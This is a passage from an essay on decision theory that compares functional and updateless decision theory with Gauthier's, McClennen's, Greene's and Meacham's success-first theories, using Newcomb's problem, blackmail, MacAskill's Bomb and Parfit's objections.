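Even theories with the same entry can disagree when the numbers change. If the payoffs are the usual 3, 0, 5 and 1, and the other agent predicts the player's move correctly only 60% of the time, an FDT agent expects 1.8 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting, so it defects. A constrained maximizer cooperates because 1.8 is more than the 1 that each would get without cooperation, though by Gauthier's own standard that makes constrained maximization a poor disposition to have in this case.

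In exploiting unconditional cooperators, an FDT agent resembles Danielson's reciprocal cooperator more than it resembles his model of Gauthier's own agent.

### Computations and policies

The main new idea is to treat a decision as the output of a computation. Gauthier's and McClennen's agents profit because somebody observes an effect of their disposition or plan. An FDT agent doesn't need to be observed. It can cooperate with a copy that has never heard of it, or take one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor finished its work before the agent was built. Leslie and Drescher had argued for similar conclusions, but neither had a formula that separated useful links from mere correlations.

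Choosing policies without updating is only partly new. Gauthier's farmer keeps a promise even after learning that doing so will leave her worse off, because always keeping such promises leaves her better off on average. The argument for paying Omega in Nesov's problem is very similar. But the farmer has made a promise and often faces such exchanges, whereas UDT recommends paying Omega even though the agent has promised nothing and plays only once.

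The step from the older theories to UDT is short, as Greene's earlier work shows. His dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), starts from Gauthier and McClennen and arrives at *inceptive maximization*, the rule of following the plan that would have maximized expected value at the beginning. Greene thought this completed Gauthier's project. He also argued that the cases that trouble ordinary maximizers, such as Parfit's hitchhiker, are Newcomb problems in which the million-dollar box is already open. Yudkowsky and Soares drew the same comparison four years later.

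Some people arrive at the idea without reading any of this literature. In a later blog post, Schwarz reports that many of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class were not following EDT. After some discussion, they agreed that they would also take one box if both boxes were transparent, because committing to one box would make the million likely.

### Judging a theory by its results

The theories are most clearly alike in how their proponents defend them. Gauthier called a disposition rational if it yields at least as much utility as any alternative, McClennen wanted rationality to be an asset rather than a liability, and Yudkowsky wanted rational agents to win. Greene groups Gauthier, McClennen and Christopher Meacham together as *success-first* decision theorists, and compares their method to a drug trial, which varies the treatment and controls for everything else. In Newcomb's problem,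 taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more if we vary the *act* and hold the contents of the box fixed, but if we vary the *decision theory*, agents whose theory recommends taking one box usually get the million.

Greene excludes trials in which someone rewards or punishes agents for the theory they hold, for the same reason that nobody would blame a flu drug if a poisoner killed the patients who took it. Yudkowsky had already excluded these cases by limiting his claims to decision-determined problems.

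Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* comes closest to UDT. His agent follows the complete strategy she would have chosen with her initial beliefs, before she had any evidence, so she doesn't need to have made a plan. Greene sees a difficulty if the agent evaluates strategies causally. A one-boxing strategy then helps only if the prediction hasn't been made yet, and an agent without evidence doesn't know the date. With the usual payoffs and a nearly perfect predictor, she should adopt the strategy only if she thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that the prediction is still to come. Greene suggests that FDT might solve this problem because it doesn't depend on time or causation.

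But Greene also sets a limit that FDT lacks. If the prediction came before the agent was born, her decision theory could not have influenced it, so he thinks the case doesn't test her rationality. This limit matters in a case that Schwarz calls Procreation. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. So FDT recommends that he have children, which leaves him worse off than a follower of CDT would be. Under Greene's limit, the father's choice gives him no reason to have children.

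One reader objected that the story is inconsistent if every father in the line must have had the same reason, since the line has to start somewhere. Schwarz replied that he meant the link between father and son to be only probable, and that he couldn't see how FDT agents do better in such cases, even statistically.

### Which processes run the same computation?

Because FDT looks beyond causation, it faces a problem that the older theories avoid. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher Will MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The two machines compute different things if the sign means the same on both, and the same thing if it means the opposite on the foreign one. MacAskill doubts that there is any further fact about which interpretation is right. If there isn't, there may be no fact about whether a predictor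 is running the agent's algorithm, or about what FDT recommends.

MacAskill points out that a predictor doesn't need to model anyone's reasoning. It might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. An FDT agent would treat that as a mere correlation and take both boxes. Abram Demski suggested in comments on a draft that defenders of FDT could accept this. MacAskill thought this would give up much of the theory's appeal, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

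*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 blog essay, describes two predictors whose forecasts always agree. One checks for a gene that correlates with two-boxing, and the other simulates the agent. FDT recommends taking both boxes against the gene-checker and one box against the simulator, even though anyone who knew one forecast would know the other.

Drescher's distinction supplies a reasonable answer, since different reasoning by the agent would have changed the simulation but not the gene. However, this answer requires knowing what would be true if a mathematical function returned a different output. Schwarz compares this to supposing that there is a largest prime number, from which a mathematician can derive anything. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such suppositions. They reply that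 mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, although either the conjecture or its negation is impossible.

That reply seems fair for an agent that hasn't yet worked out what it will do, but it leaves open which other processes would have changed along with the agent's choice. Gauthier never had to answer this question, because ordinary causes connect a person's character to what others see in her face.

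### Blackmail and the bomb

Schwarz finds it insane to accept ruin rather than pay a blackmailer $1. The victim has already been blackmailed and can no longer avoid it, so he can't see why it should matter that people who refuse to pay are rarely blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

The case for refusing is weak unless the blackmailer is extremely accurate. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer misjudges people with probability e. Someone who would refuse loses $1,000,000 × e on average, and someone who would pay loses $1 × (1 − e). Refusing is the better policy only if e is below about one in a million. Against a blackmailer who is right 99% of the time, an FDT agent should pay too.

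MacAskill's counterexample, Bomb, is an extreme case of this. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box only if a simulation of you took the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying she predicted you would take the right box. FDT recommends the left. Judged from before the prediction, that policy saves $100 and almost never kills anyone, so it looks better unless burning to death is at least as bad as losing $10²⁶.

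MacAskill argues that this violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, the basic principle that you should take the best option when you know exactly what each one will bring. But a passenger who pays the desert driver after getting home violates it too, so Gauthier and McClennen, like defenders of FDT, would have to reject it. The principle is close to the separability condition that McClennen gave up in 1990.

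A commenter on MacAskill's essay noticed that Bomb works as an objection only if the simulated agent sees a bomb in the left box. If the simulation shows an empty left box, an updateless agent can take the left box when it is empty and the right one when it holds a bomb.

Demski replied there that "UDT gets the most utility" means it does best by its own prior, the probabilities that the agent starts with. He thought that anyone who states a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and judge the agents over that whole procedure. MacAskill had objected that, by this standard, someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches should eat avocado even after finding that she prefers hummus. Demski answered that the best policy by her prior is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer. This answers the sandwich objection, but someone looking at a bomb can still ask why her prior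 should matter now.

Success by the prior also depends on which beings the agent expects to meet. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, the expected value of paying is $4,950 × (1 − p) and that of refusing is $10,000 × p, so refusing is better when p is above about a third.

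Schwarz proposes another way to build agents that resist blackmail, by changing what they want. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather expose the blackmailer than pay, and one who cares about her twin will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Frank had made the same case for anger and guilt in 1988. Schwarz's approach covers most situations people face, but these agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

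### Parfit's objection again

Parfit objected to Gauthier that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. He was attacking the inference that an act is rational because the disposition behind it is useful. FDT's *rule* does not need that inference, because it evaluates the agent's output directly.

FDT also handles some of Parfit's examples better than Gauthier did. The man who takes a drug to defeat a robber has no reason under FDT to burn his manuscripts, because the robber's behaviour doesn't depend on whether he burns them. The desert driver's decision does depend on whether the passenger would pay, so FDT tells the passenger to pay. The case of the man threatened over a coconut is harder to classify. If the threat was a lapse that had nothing to do with how he would respond, FDT tells him to hand over the coconut. If it came from someone who tries to threaten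 only people who would give in, and who on this rare occasion misread him, FDT may tell him to refuse and die, as in Bomb.

The *arguments* for FDT are more open to Parfit's objection. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave as though one had. They add that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange if a different theory were correct. Parfit could agree about the daughter and still deny that her acts are rational, just as he agreed that the man in the desert had every reason to become trustworthy.

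MacAskill gives essentially this answer. His *Global CDT* applies CDT separately to acts, characters and rules, so defecting can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. He adds that the theory you should want your daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in, since nobody would want her to follow FDT in a world where people burned its followers at the stake. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer not to call a theory rational if it advises people to stop using it. This standard is coherent, but Parfit had already declined to adopt it.

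In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied (2026) tries to end the dispute by conceding Parfit's point. Schmied asks the reader to commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to precommit to. Someone who does this pays the desert driver, refuses the blackmailer and takes the box with the bomb, but can admit that these acts are irrational. Schmied thinks the rationalists' stronger claims are closer to the truth, but offers this version to people who find those claims absurd.

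Schmied also argues that Global CDT can't recommend paying in counterfactual mugging if the coin was bound to land tails, because an agent who has learned this no longer gives the other outcome any weight. His own proposal depends on people being able to bind themselves by deciding to, which Kavka doubted in the toxin puzzle. Schmied thinks they can, as when someone resolves at night to get up early and then does. He leaves open the empirical question of whether people would keep such a resolution once they saw the bomb.
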